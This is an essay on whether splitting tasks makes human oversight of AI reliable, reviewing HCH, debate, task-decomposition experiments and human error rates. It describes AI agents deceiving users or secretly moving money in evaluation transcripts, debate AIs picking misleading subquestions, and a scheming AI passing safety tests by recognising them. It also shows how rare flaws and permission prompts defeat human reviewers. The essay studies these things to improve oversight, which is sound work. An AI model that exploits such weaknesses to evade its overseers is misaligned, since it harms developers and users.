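John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks these results were predictable, though he presented his argument as an uncharitable rant that conveyed his intuitions, not his considered view. He compares HCH to an infinite bureaucracy. He thinks bureaucracies fail because it is hard to coordinate people and to divide work so that each person can do her part without understanding everyone else's. HCH's defenders say that real bureaucracies fail because officials pursue their own interests, while copies of one person would all be trying to help. Wentworth replies that most officials are decent people who are already trying to help.

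In one of his examples, a business owner knows what she wants from a contract and a lawyer knows the law. He expects them to write a worse contract together than an owner who is also an expert in contract law would write alone. In his experience, product designers and software engineers have the same difficulty. Nobody has found a general solution, though anyone who did could make a great deal of money.

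Wentworth accepts that people can split some problems. Assembly lines and competitive markets do it well, and he is more hopeful about splitting problems in mathematics than problems that involve the real world. But a safety plan that relies on splitting has to split every sub-problem that comes up, and a single sub-problem that people can't split may ruin the result.

An engineer in the comments described a similar experience. He wrote that ten people can design a better device than one, but only because they constantly explain things to one another until their knowledge of the whole overlaps. The best way to fix a problem with a laser might be to change an algorithm, and somebody has to know enough about both to see that. He expected the project to collapse if 100 people each spent a tenth as much time on it.

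Other commenters disagreed. One pointed out that companies hire more people because groups achieve things that individuals can't. Wentworth agreed but said this wasn't a sufficient reply, since nobody in the tree is allowed to do a large part of the work.

Dai, who is sceptical of HCH, doubted the comparison with human organisations. Economists attribute many of firms' inefficiencies to conflicting interests among their people, and he asked why the familiar problems would remain if those conflicts vanished and labour were free. Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal and still had plenty of coordination problems. Another commenter described a shared house during the pandemic. The housemates trusted one another but spent hours each week negotiating rules, until they agreed that each of them would pay the house for any infection risk they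 took. The payments helped because nobody had known how much a given outing mattered to someone else. Dai thought that an enormous tree of free workers could find out such things even if the process was slow.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, had doubted that the relay would work. He had predicted that one sample problem would take more than fifty times as long this way, requiring over 250 hours of work and about 1,500 players. But he is more optimistic than Wentworth about trees of AI systems, because once developers had worked out an elaborate procedure for dividing tasks, they could give it to every copy, while a human organisation has to train each new employee. He also expects that a large enough tree could use methods that no human organisation can. Wentworth found the point about shared procedures persuasive and said that testing it on people should be a high priority.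 The point about size did not persuade him, since bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

Both sides have a point, and the relay gives a little evidence about how much using copies would help. Copies of one person share a vocabulary, habits and goals, which removes much of the friction between a lawyer and a client, but they don't share what each has just read. The relay player quoted above said that taking over from a stranger felt much like returning to his own project after a break without having written down what to do next, a problem copies would also have.

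### Where explicit parts beat expert impressions

Psychologists have found many tasks on which a simple explicit procedure does at least as well as an expert's overall impression. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend, with those of a statistical formula. In nearly all of them the formula did as well or better. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 136 such studies. The clinicians were clearly more accurate in eight, and the rest divided about evenly between ties and studies in which the formula was more accurate.

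Lewis Goldberg's 1970 work bears more directly on tacit knowledge. He fitted a simple formula to each of 29 clinicians' judgments of whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, based on a personality test. The formulas were generally at least as accurate as the clinicians, because they applied the same weights every time. Clinicians might have struggled to explain how they weighed the test scores, but a few explicit numbers captured most of what was useful in their judgments. So an expert's method may have a simple description even if she can't state it.

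These results also have limits as evidence for splitting. The formulas worked on large numbers of similar cases that had the same few facts recorded about each. Except in studies like Goldberg's, researchers usually set the weights by looking at past outcomes, which developers won't have when they ask an AI to design a new security system. Someone who knew the subject had usually chosen which facts to record. Robyn Dawes found in the 1970s that even crude formulas with equal weights predict well if they use the right facts. He concluded that experts are much better at choosing and coding information than at combining it. If he was right, a formula can combine the parts of a judgment, but an expert still has to choose them.

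Whether splitting improves a numerical estimate seems to depend on the quantity. One question that Ought collected is how many cells there are in an adult *Paedophryne amauensis*, a very small frog. Few people have an intuition for the answer, but they can estimate the frog's volume and divide it by the volume of a cell. In 1994 Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong reported experiments in which 280 people made 1,078 estimates. Splitting improved accuracy for extreme and uncertain quantities but often made estimates of more familiar quantities worse.

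Suppose someone multiplies three estimates instead of guessing the answer directly. Each estimate is typically too high or too low by a factor of two, and the errors are independent. On a logarithmic scale, the typical error grows with the square root of the number of parts, so the product is typically wrong by a factor of 2<sup>√3</sup>, or about 3.3. That is much better than a direct guess that would have been wrong by a factor of 100, but worse than one that would have been wrong by a factor of two.

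MacGregor and Armstrong also gave people the sub-questions, and could see which splits had worked because they knew the true values. An overseer usually has neither ready-made sub-questions nor true values to check against.

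## Who chooses the split and who combines the answers

When a task doesn't come with sub-questions, somebody has to split it up, and somebody has to combine the answers into a conclusion. If either job takes sound judgment about the whole task, the scheme still depends on the kind of judgment its designers hoped to do without.

A split can be wrong even when every answer below it is right. In the prime-counting example, suppose somebody divides the range at 509 and by mistake puts 509 in both halves. The lower half then contains 97 primes and the upper half 76, which makes 173 instead of 172, because 509 is prime and counts twice. The people at the leaves have still judged every number correctly, and whoever combined the two counts has added correctly.

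Wei Dai compared splitting tasks to programming, since in both cases somebody has to break a job into parts and can make a mistake. He was discussing whether an AI in training might find and exploit weaknesses in its overseer. Like many bugs, the overlap in the prime count can stay hidden. If the halves overlap at 512 instead, the total is right because 512 isn't prime, so anyone who tried the method on that split would conclude that it worked.

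### Rules, people and AI systems

The simplest way to split a task is by a fixed rule, such as cutting a book into sections of equal length, as OpenAI researchers did when they trained a model to summarise whole books. But the importance of a detail often depends on something in another section. A good summary of chapter 3 of a detective novel may leave out the gardener's limp, which identifies the murderer in chapter 30. Nobody can adjust a fixed rule to suit a particular case, but an attacker who knows the rule can plan around it. For example, if each person reads one hour of a server's log, an attacker can make forty failed logins from one address look harmless by spreading them over forty hours.

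In amplification, the overseer chooses the sub-questions and can adjust them as the answers come in. She can also forget to ask an important one. In OpenAI's network example, people could correctly answer all her questions about the servers and routers while an attacker phones the help desk and persuades someone to reset a password. An AI that imitates the overseer will probably leave out the same question.

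In debate, the AI systems under supervision split the task. They may know far more about it than the judge, so they can find splits that she couldn't. But an AI that is rewarded for winning has a reason to choose parts that are true but irrelevant. For example, to argue that a contract is good for a city, it might show that the price is the lowest on offer, the supplier has always delivered on time, and work can start in June. The judge could confirm all three without ever hearing about the clause that lets the supplier double the price after a year.

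In debate, the opponent can object that the three facts don't establish the conclusion. A later version of debate also restricts splits in which a small error in one part can overturn the whole argument. But judges can still overlook missing evidence, as they did in Ought's film-review experiment.

### An experiment in which the AI chose the split

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, split questions and asked people to supply some of the answers. The researchers used the questions on which the model was least confident, where human help ought to matter most.

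For each question, the model wrote a list of subtasks, nearly nine on average, answered each one, and stated its confidence between 0 and 1. A person had to answer the subtasks where its confidence was below 0.8, about a fifth of them. People could also overrule the model's more confident answers. The model then combined the answers into a final one in a single step. The 59 participants had experience rating AI output but were not experts in the subjects.

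The table gives the number of questions each method got right. Where several people answered a question, the majority answer counts.

| Test set | Questions | People alone | Model alone | Split and recombined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FACTS Search (facts to look up online) | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| QuALITY (questions about long stories) | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
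| BIG-Bench (puzzles and reasoning) | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Hidden Agenda (deception) | 7 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| SHADE-Arena (deception) | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Web of Lies (deception) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 46 | 36 |

Compared with people working alone, accuracy rose by 10 percentage points on FACTS Search, 25 on QuALITY and 18 on Humanity's Last Exam. It fell by 41.7 points on GPQA Diamond and dropped to zero on all three deception sets. (The paper's introduction gives the change on deception as zero, but its detailed results show that the accuracy itself was zero.)

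FACTS Search is the best case for splitting because many of its questions chain several facts together, such as which politician took up a post in the year that two other things happened. People can look up each fact separately, and the model only has to combine them. The gain on QuALITY is less relevant to human oversight, because people answered only 0.5 percent of the subtasks and the result merely matched the model's own score.

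The GPQA questions that went wrong required several kinds of expert knowledge at once, such as reading a molecule's spectrum while also working out its symmetry. On some of them the model answered every subtask itself with a confidence of at least 0.90, passed nothing to a person and still got the final answer wrong. Nothing in the recombination step could catch this. (The correct GPQA option also always appeared first on the list, which could have helped people working alone, though Xu and colleagues doubt that it mattered much.)

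In some BIG-Bench logic puzzles, the model wrote subtasks for translating each character's statement into formal logic, but none for the difficult part, working out which combination of statements could be true. The recombination step had to do that.

### How the question about deception disappeared

Each item in the deception sets was a transcript of an AI assistant at work, and the task was to judge whether the assistant's behaviour was suspicious. In one transcript, an AI tutor chats with a user about gardening while trying to get them to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split this item into ten subtasks on topics such as weeds, ground-cover plants and keeping cats away. In another, an agent secretly moves money to an unauthorised account. GPT-5-mini wrote 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and payment checks, and answered all of them itself.

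Xu and colleagues blame the splitting instructions, which led the model to break up the subject matter of the conversation. Whether the tutor is deceiving anyone depends on its conduct over the whole conversation and can't be judged from any single piece of gardening advice. The subtasks left that question out, so even correct answers to them couldn't settle it. The participants could see the original question on their screens, but the procedure collected only their answers to the subtasks.

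Guessing would have got about half of these yes-or-no questions right, so a score of zero out of 17 suggests that many of the final answers didn't address the question. The model had the ability, since it got 14 of the 17 right when it answered each whole question directly.

The gain on FACTS Search is only two questions, and Web of Lies contributed only four questions. Experts might have done much better on the science questions, and a stronger model or a different prompt might have produced better splits. The failure on deception is hard to attribute to chance, but it may be specific to one set of instructions.

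Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, changed the instructions. Their model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, had to state the overall objective first and then explain how each subtask served it. A person also reviewed the combined answer. This time there was no collapse on SHADE-Arena. People working with the split got 71.7 percent right, the same as Gemini alone.

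But with the split, people corrected fewer of the model's mistakes. Across the study's eight test sets, people working alone were right on 36.2 percent of the questions that Gemini got wrong, compared with 21.8 percent for people using the split. Accuracy on the questions that Gemini got right rose by 11.5 points, so overall accuracy still rose slightly, from 62.5 to 64.5 percent. That small gain doesn't make up for the loss when the overseer's job is to catch the model's errors. The study didn't randomly assign people to the conditions, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the change.

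One item shows how a split can steer people. Raters had to choose between two replies to a user who worried that writing for streaming audiences had changed the art. All three unaided raters chose reply A, as the original user had. One of Gemini's subtasks was to decide which reply gave "a more empathetic and detailed validation of the user's concern", and B was already filled in with 100 percent confidence. All three raters who saw the subtasks chose B. Another subtask showed that the two replies shared most of their text, which might have weakened the case for B, but the final answer didn't reflect this. B isn't clearly wrong, because the choice is a matter of taste and the raters hadn't seen the earlier conversation. But if B really was more empathetic, the choice of question favoured it even though the answer was accurate.

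In another item, raters had to find a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after a certain Danish musician and 60 years after a certain Danish film producer. The split suggested possible people to start from. The three raters started from different people and ended with three different wrong directors. One started from Ole Olsen, born in 1863, who was a Danish film producer but not the one the puzzle required. Gemini had found the right director when it answered the question without splitting it. The hard part is finding people whose birth years fit together, and a subtask about one person leaves that out.

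### Ten papers with the same weak point

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) raise two objections to splitting tasks, one about the parts and one about recombining them. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute and include Geoffrey Irving, first author of the original debate proposal. They consider a plan in which AI agents do most of the research into whether the next AI is safe to release. The research must produce a single estimate of the probability that the new AI is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal.

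Some parts of this task remain hard after splitting. For example, one sub-question might be how much an experiment on a small model, deliberately trained to misbehave, reveals about the new AI. Experts may disagree about the answer even though the question concerns only one experiment, and a wrong answer undermines every conclusion that relies on that experiment.

The objection about recombination applies even if people judge every part correctly. Suppose ten papers each give evidence that the new AI isn't scheming. Together they look reassuring, but if they all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave and that theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten may be misleading.

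An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Before reading the papers, a reviewer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the AI is scheming. Each paper reports one test, which the AI passed. An AI that isn't scheming always passes. A scheming AI has a 10 percent chance of being able to tell tests from real use, in which case it passes every test. Otherwise, it passes each test half the time.

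For a single paper, a scheming AI's chance of passing is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55. Ten people each read one paper and correctly report this figure. If the reviewer multiplies the ten figures, she gets 0.55<sup>10</sup> and puts the probability of scheming at about 0.25 percent.

But an AI that can recognise one test can recognise them all. Its real chance of passing all ten is 0.9 × 0.5<sup>10</sup> + 0.1, or about 0.101, so the probability of scheming is 0.101 / 1.101, or about 9.2 percent. More papers of the same kind barely lower it. With a hundred of them, the correct figure is still about 9 percent, while multiplication gives a probability far below one in a trillion.

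The error is in the multiplication, and rechecking the ten readers' work would not reveal it because none of them made a mistake. According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing oversight schemes have no satisfactory way to avoid this error. Debate, for instance, treats a claim as following logically from its parts, but here each part is a probability, and the reviewer also has to know how the uncertainties are related.

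She could look for papers that depend on one another, and some are easy to spot, such as two that use the same technique. But comparing papers two at a time can miss dependencies among three or more. If someone tosses two coins and records whether they match, any two of the three results are independent of each other, yet those two determine the third. Ten papers form only 45 pairs, but 1,013 groups of two or more. The dependencies can also change. If the new AI learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that had set this possibility aside becomes unreliable at once.

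An AI could instead pick out the few most important papers, which would leave fewer connections to account for. Bowkis and colleagues point out that the reviewer then has to trust the AI's choice. They also suggest using a Bayesian belief network, a diagram from engineering safety assessments that records how pieces of evidence depend on one another. Such a network would get the arithmetic in the example right, but someone would still have to decide which connections to draw and how strong they are.

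Bowkis and colleagues grant that splitting helps as long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole task, but they leave open how often this is true of AI safety research. The example suggests that easier parts aren't enough, because each paper is far easier to judge than the evidence as a whole, and the reviewer's estimate is still too low by a factor of more than thirty. If the developer releases any AI with less than a 1 percent chance of scheming, she approves this one, though she would have refused if she had read nothing and stayed at 50 percent.

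### Can people check the split by splitting again?

Defenders reply that choosing a split and combining answers are tasks too, so people can split and check them like any other task. In HCH, a person can ask a copy of herself how to divide a question, or whether the answers she has received support a conclusion. In debate, the opponent can attack the claim that the parts imply the whole. This could lead to a regress, since each new question may itself need splitting and combining.

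In the prime-counting example, the regress stops immediately. To catch the overlap at 509, someone only has to check whether the upper range starts one number after the lower range ends. Anyone can do that without knowing what a prime is. Checking every split this way adds 1,023 questions to the tree, and none of them needs splitting.

Asking a small question would also have caught the worst failure in the experiment by Xu and colleagues: would the answers to ten questions about gardening reveal whether the tutor is deceiving someone? Nearly everyone would say no, even without reading the transcript. The procedure failed partly because nobody had to answer that question, which supports the defenders.

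Checking whether a list of relevant questions is missing something is harder. The overseer defending a network might ask whether she has overlooked any kind of attack. She can split this into attacks through hardware, staff, suppliers and anything else, but "anything else" is the question she started with. Asking it again may still help. If each round finds half of the remaining gaps, about one in a thousand will be left after ten rounds. But more rounds won't reveal an attack through the help desk if no one in the tree would ever think of it.

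Good questions also often depend on earlier answers. A doctor may think of asking whether a patient keeps birds only after tests have ruled out the usual causes of a cough. If she wants a copy of herself to suggest the next question, she has to write down everything she has learned so far. As the work goes on, her request gets longer and covers more of the case, and answering it may be no easier than making the diagnosis. People do get stuck on hard problems, which is difficult to explain if finding the next question is always a small task. Christiano found it hard to get stuck in his game of proposing splits, but he could see the whole task while he played.

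Much depends on whether somebody names the assumption the ten papers share, because ten readers can then each check whether their own paper relies on it. Debate gives an AI a reason to look for the assumption, since exposing it could win the argument. But two debaters that share training data, or are copies of the same model, may also share a blind spot. Bowkis and colleagues list both among the reasons why errors in AI research may be correlated.

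Naming the assumption doesn't settle how likely it is to be false, and the conclusion depends heavily on that. In the example, the chance that a scheming AI could recognise the tests was 10 percent. If that chance is 1 percent, the probability of scheming after ten passed tests is about 1.1 percent, and if it is 30 percent, the probability is about 23 percent. So the reviewer's tree needs at least one leaf question about how likely a scheming AI is to know when researchers are testing it. That question is short but hard, and no known procedure settles it.

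## How often people err on simple judgments

Even if someone splits a task so well that every leaf question is as easy as reading a dial, people will still get some of the answers wrong. Engineers have counted misread dials for decades because one wrong reading can matter in a power station or an aircraft.

### Reading and copying

In 1980 Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann drafted a handbook of human error for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator. Their method, THERP (technique for human error rate prediction), gives each routine act a nominal error probability, the chance that a trained worker gets it wrong under average conditions. The figure is 1 in 1,000 for reading a digital display, 3 in 1,000 for a meter with a pointer and 1 in 100 for a graph. Writing down a number of more than three digits adds 1 in 1,000.

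Some of these figures are adjusted from experimental results. In one study, British naval petty officers read meters from 30 inches away and made 60 errors in 2,520 readings, or 2.4 percent, where an error was any reading off by more than one unit in the last digit. Operators seldom need such precision, so Swain and Guttmann divided the rate by ten and rounded up to 0.3 percent. In another study, people who read a digital clock as fast as they could made 4 errors in 800 readings, or 0.5 percent, including slips of memory and writing. The handbook's figure for reading a display is a fifth of that, 0.1 percent, because operators have time to look again.

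The low figures therefore apply to someone who is not rushed and only needs to be roughly right. Where Swain and Guttmann had no measurements, they relied on people who knew the work, and they expected their estimates to be somewhat pessimistic. They also counted mistakes that people correct at once, such as trying to put a key into a lock upside down.

The handbook's largest gap for oversight is that it gives no figure for errors of judgment, because Swain and Guttmann had too few recorded cases to estimate one. They could estimate how often an operator misreads whether a needle is past a marked limit, but not how often she is wrong about what to do next.

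HEART (human error assessment and reduction technique), which Jerry Williams introduced in 1985, assigns error rates to broad types of work instead of single acts. The rate is 2 percent for fast, well-practised routine work that takes little skill, and 0.04 percent for a thoroughly familiar task that a trained person repeats several times an hour. The analyst multiplies the rate by a factor for each condition that makes errors more likely. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, put the maximum multiplier at about 17 for unfamiliarity with the task, 11 for time pressure, 4 for distraction and 1.4 for boredom. If time pressure is half as bad as it could be, the multiplier is 1 + 0.5 × (11 − 1) = 6, which raises an error rate of 0.04 percent to 0.24 percent and one of 2 percent to 12 percent.

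These multipliers are rough. Bell and Williams found usable error data in 180 of some 25,000 papers and other sources, and set the maximums partly by expert judgment. Still, a person who makes almost no mistakes on an easy task when she has plenty of time may make considerably more when she has a thousand more to finish before a deadline.

Clinical researchers have counted copying errors on a much larger scale, usually by comparing a database with the forms or records behind it. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pooled studies published between 1978 and 2008. When one person typed data from a form, 0.29 percent of the fields were wrong. When two people typed the same form and somebody resolved the differences, 0.14 percent were wrong. When staff had to find the information in a patient's medical record and transfer it to a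 form, the error rate was 6.57 percent, with individual studies ranging from 0.7 to almost 28 percent.

That is more than twenty times the rate for typing, although both jobs consist of copying facts. A person copying from a medical record has to find the right entry first, and may have to decide which of three blood pressure readings to use. Answering a leaf question that comes with all the necessary context is like typing from a form, but if the person has to find the context herself, the rate for medical records is the better guide.

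Error rates also differ between groups doing the same job. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* reports double-entry results from four study sites. The best had 212 errors in about 1.4 million fields (0.015 percent), and the worst had 22,479 in about 1.1 million (2.12 percent). Training and auditing probably help. *Quality control of phenotypic forms data* describes a diabetes project that certified its data-entry staff, retyped a 5 percent sample of the forms every quarter and rechecked any type of form with an error rate above 0.5 percent. The project's overall error rate was 0.1 percent. Rates from different projects are only loosely comparable, however, because different ways of counting errors can change a rate by a factor of two or more, as Garza and colleagues found.

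### Noticing somebody else's mistake

Many leaf questions require a person to check an AI's work, and people are much worse at noticing mistakes than these rates for reading and typing suggest. Swain and Guttmann estimate that a checker misses 10 percent of another worker's errors with a written list, 20 percent without one, and only 1 percent if she has to take her own measurement. Garza and colleagues cite error rates of 16 to 30 percent for human inspection in other fields.

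Research on data entry also supports doing a job twice. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry*, a study of four drug trials, recommends typing the data twice because this removes far more errors than reading the entries aloud or checking them by eye. It works even if the same person types both times. This complicates the argument that checking is easier than producing. Looking over a column of numbers takes less effort than retyping it, partly because the checker can do it without really reading them.

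People do worst when nothing directs their attention to the fault. Suppose an operator walks through a nuclear plant once a day without a checklist. Somebody has left a valve in the wrong position, and nothing at the valve shows which position is correct. Swain and Guttmann estimate that she'll overlook it nine times out of ten on the first day. On later days she is even more likely to miss it, because she has already walked past it without noticing.

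This supports the defenders of splitting. An operator who is asked whether valve 12 is open will rarely get it wrong, so a good leaf question can turn a fault she'd almost certainly miss into one she'd almost certainly catch. But somebody has to think to ask about valve 12. A narrow question can also rest on a false assumption, such as that a meter is working. The handbook gives a 10 percent chance that an operator looking straight at a jammed meter will fail to notice that it has jammed, even though she may read the number perfectly.

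### Labels and answer keys

The experimenter knows a dial's true reading, but people write the labels for photographs and the answer keys for exam questions, and these contain mistakes too.

In 2021 Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller looked for wrong labels in ten standard test sets for machine learning. A program flagged examples on which a trained model confidently disagreed with the label, and online workers then checked flagged examples, with five workers reviewing each one. On average, at least 3.3 percent of the labels were wrong. They found 15 wrong labels out of 10,000 in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 2,916 out of 50,000 (5.8 percent) in ImageNet, a collection of photographs. These are minimums, because nobody checked the examples the program hadn't flagged.

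ImageNet's labels came largely from online workers who judged whether a photograph showed a particular object, a task very similar to the question about the bus. Some of the mistakes are debatable, because many photographs show several objects but have only one label, and ImageNet's thousand categories include more than a hundred breeds of dog.

Later audits examined harder questions. In a 2025 paper, Aryo Gema and colleagues rechecked 5,700 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, and estimated that 6.5 percent of the exam's questions have a fault such as a wrong answer or unclear wording. The same year FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory, examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and reported that published research contradicted the official answer to about 29 percent of them. The exam's reviewers didn't have to fully verify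 an answer if doing so would take more than five minutes.

Faults like these make any human error rate measured against an answer key less accurate. If the key is wrong on 6 percent of the questions, a person who answers every question correctly scores 94 percent.

### Questions meant to be trivial

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct recent test, *Humanity's First Exam*, using questions they considered simple for anyone. They wanted failure by a leading AI model to look absurd, so they wrote questions that need only common sense or ordinary perception, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and kept those that at least one model had got wrong. Four people then answered each of 315 questions at their own pace, using only pen and paper or a plain notepad, and typically took a minute and a half per question.

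They were right 80.3 percent of the time.

A reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 wrong answers to the person answering and four to the question or the answer key. For instance, when one question asked about an event that never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty. When asked to list the capital letters in a sentence, three out of four left one out or added one. People did worst on questions about arithmetic, rules and logic (about 76 percent right) and best on questions about pictures (84 percent).

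Kelly and colleagues then discarded every question that fewer than three of the four people had answered correctly, leaving 251. An audit removed another 115, along with their variants, for ambiguity, errors in the answer key and similar faults. People answered the remaining 136 correctly 90.8 percent of the time. This higher figure is weak evidence of how reliable people are on easy questions, because the researchers had removed the questions people most often got wrong. Even if all the questions had been equally hard, the same rule would have raised the average from 80 to about 88 percent.

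Before the audit, people's accuracy on the 251 questions was also 90.8 percent, based on the published counts (159 questions with four right answers and 92 with three). If faulty questions had caused many of the mistakes, removing those questions should have raised the score, so the reviewer was probably right to blame the people rather than the questions.

It is less clear whether 80 percent is typical of easy questions. The participants couldn't use a calculator or copy and paste, which an overseer normally could. The questions were also an odd selection because an AI model had failed on each one, although people and models had trouble with different kinds. The result does show that researchers can badly misjudge how reliable people will be on questions that look trivial.

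People can do much better on a narrow task. In *EgoPass-Bench* (2026), two people labelled changes to objects in first-person videos. One chose the wrong change for 2 of 311 objects (0.6 percent) and the other for 8 of 337 (2.4 percent). Those rates cover only objects that each person had identified and that matched the reference list, so they leave out anything the person overlooked.

Questions about people are harder. *PsycheMME* (2026) had five annotators answer 300 questions about social situations in videos, and each agreed with 84 to 87 percent of the official answers. The questions were not meant to be trivial, and an annotator who disagrees with the official answer about someone's motives may be right.

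Some mistakes come from not paying attention. *Analyzing Repetition and Interference Effects in Memory-Constrained User Simulators* (2026) reports a study that recruited 241 people online to listen to short passages and answer questions about them. Forty of them, or about one in six, failed at least one attention check, a question included only to catch people who aren't paying attention. The error rate per check could be much lower. If everyone had faced four checks, an error rate of about 4.4 percent on each would have produced the same result.

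The other 201 people were right 67 percent of the time on questions with a single correct option, but only 35 percent of the time when that option was "none of the above". This was a test of memory, so the scores don't carry over to an overseer who has the text in front of her. But a checker often has to conclude that none of the options is good enough, and people found that unusually hard here.

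### When flaws are rare

In most tests of how well people catch flaws, a large share of the items are flawed, often half. This saves money because researchers need many flawed items to measure how often people miss one. But an overseer may see hundreds of sound steps for each faulty one, and people miss a larger share of flaws when flaws are rare.

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed in 2005 that people miss more targets in a visual search when the targets are rare. Their participants looked at cluttered images and reported whether each contained a tool. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when only one in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before reporting a find.

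Suppose a developer tests an overseer on a balanced set, finds that she misses 7 percent of the flaws, and then gives her 10,000 steps, of which 100 are flawed. The developer expects her to miss 7 of the 100 flawed steps, but she will miss 30 if she behaves like the people in the experiment.

Her overall accuracy might even improve when flaws are rare. The rates for sound steps in this example are invented. If she also rejects 3 percent of the sound steps on the balanced test, she is wrong on 5 percent of all steps. When flaws are rare, she becomes less inclined to object and perhaps rejects only 0.1 percent of the sound steps. She is then wrong on about 0.4 percent of all steps, even though she misses four times the share of flaws. Someone who approved everything without reading it would be right 99 percent of the time.

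Other researchers have disputed the cause of this effect. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that it largely disappeared when people could correct their last answer, which suggests that many misses happened because people had got used to pressing "no" and pressed it by mistake. In reply, Wolfe's group found that people searching simulated luggage X-rays still missed rare targets even when they could correct their answers. An undo button may therefore be worth having, but it won't help people who never saw the flaw.

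The effect also occurs among experts doing their own jobs. In 2013, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe reported slipping 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into a hospital's routine screening over nine months. Radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. When radiologists read the same set in a session where half the cases showed cancer, they missed 12 percent. There is less evidence about written material, but Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock found a similar pattern in 2018 when people sorted emails, some with malicious attachments.

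### Long sessions and permission prompts

People also get worse at noticing rare events as a session goes on, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth studied it in the 1940s, after radar operators on long watches had missed submarines. His participants watched a pointer tick around a dial for two hours and reported the occasional double jump. They missed about 16 percent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. Those who took a half-hour break between spells of watching didn't show this decline.

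Many AI coding agents ask the user for permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests. The company takes this as a sign that many users click without reading.

The approval rate doesn't measure how often users err, though, because careful and careless users can have almost the same rate. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 percent of requests, compared with 100 percent for a user who approves everything. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39 percent of the plans its agent proposes, which suggests that they do read those. But people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, whereas they seldom have a reason to reject a harmless command.

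Anthropic also ran an experiment that does give an error rate. An outside firm hired 1,053 people for what they understood to be a coding study. Once in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 people (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent among people who saw the command early in a session and about 5 percent among those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

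The true rate of refusal may be higher. The participants had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and Anthropic published the result to argue for an automatic check that replaces these requests. Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the timing of the dangerous command at random, so part of the decline could come from hasty people getting through more requests. But the participants knew somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Even if people working on their own computers were four times as vigilant, they would still miss almost half of such commands.

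Airports partly address the rarity of weapons and the boredom of screening by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays of real bags. Screeners then find something now and then, and their employers learn how often they miss one. A developer could also plant known flaws among leaf questions, but this would measure the miss rate only for the kinds of flaw the developer thought to plant.

### Which of these tasks resemble leaf questions

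| Task | Conditions | Error rate | Resemblance to a leaf question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading a digital display | trained operator with time to look again | 0.1% (estimate) | close, if the question only asks what the display shows |
| Reading a meter | naval petty officers, one unit of tolerance | 2.4% | close, for the same kind of question |
| Typing a field from a form | one typist | 0.29% | close, if everything needed is on the page |
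| Typing a field from a form | two typists, differences resolved | 0.14% | close, if two people answer every question |
| Finding a fact in a medical record | research staff | 6.57% | close, if the person has to find the context |
| Checking another person's work | with a written list | 10% of errors missed (estimate) | close |
| Labelling the object in a photograph | online workers | at least 5.8% | close, apart from the number of categories |
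| Answering a "trivial" question | pen and paper only | 19.7% | close, but from an unusual selection |
| Answering a social question about a video | five annotators | 14.7% | weak, because the person needs the whole scene |
| Finding a tool in a cluttered image | present in half of the images | 7% of tools missed | partial, since the task is visual |
| Finding a tool in a cluttered image | present in 1 of 100 images | 30% of tools missed | partial, but flaws may be about this rare |
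| Refusing a dangerous command | one among many routine requests | 86.4% approved | close to reviewing an AI's actions one at a time |

People err least often when they copy or report what they see. Some leaf questions require only that, and the premise looks sound for them. But overseers usually have to judge whether something is acceptable, as with the line in the log file. Checking, labelling and approving are better comparisons for those judgments, and their error rates range from about 6 percent to over 80 percent.

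How rare the flaws are depends partly on the scheme. In amplification, an overseer reads answers from AI copies. Once the AI is good, most of these answers will be sound, so she will rarely see a flaw, much like the radiologist on an ordinary working day. In debate, the judge sees a step because one side has disputed it, so she has no reason to assume it is fine. Error rates from balanced tests are therefore a better guide to her mistakes, at least before accounting for the opponent's choice of step.

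## How small error rates add up, and what repetition can repair

Some conclusions hold only if every answer below them is right. If each of n answers is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the chance that all n are right is (1 − e)<sup>n</sup>. For the 1,024 leaf questions in the prime-counting tree, that is about 0.003 percent when e is 1 percent, 36 percent when e is 0.1 percent, and 90 percent when e is 0.01 percent. Even a person who gets 99 questions in 100 right, and so seems reliable, would make about ten mistakes on average in a tree of this size.

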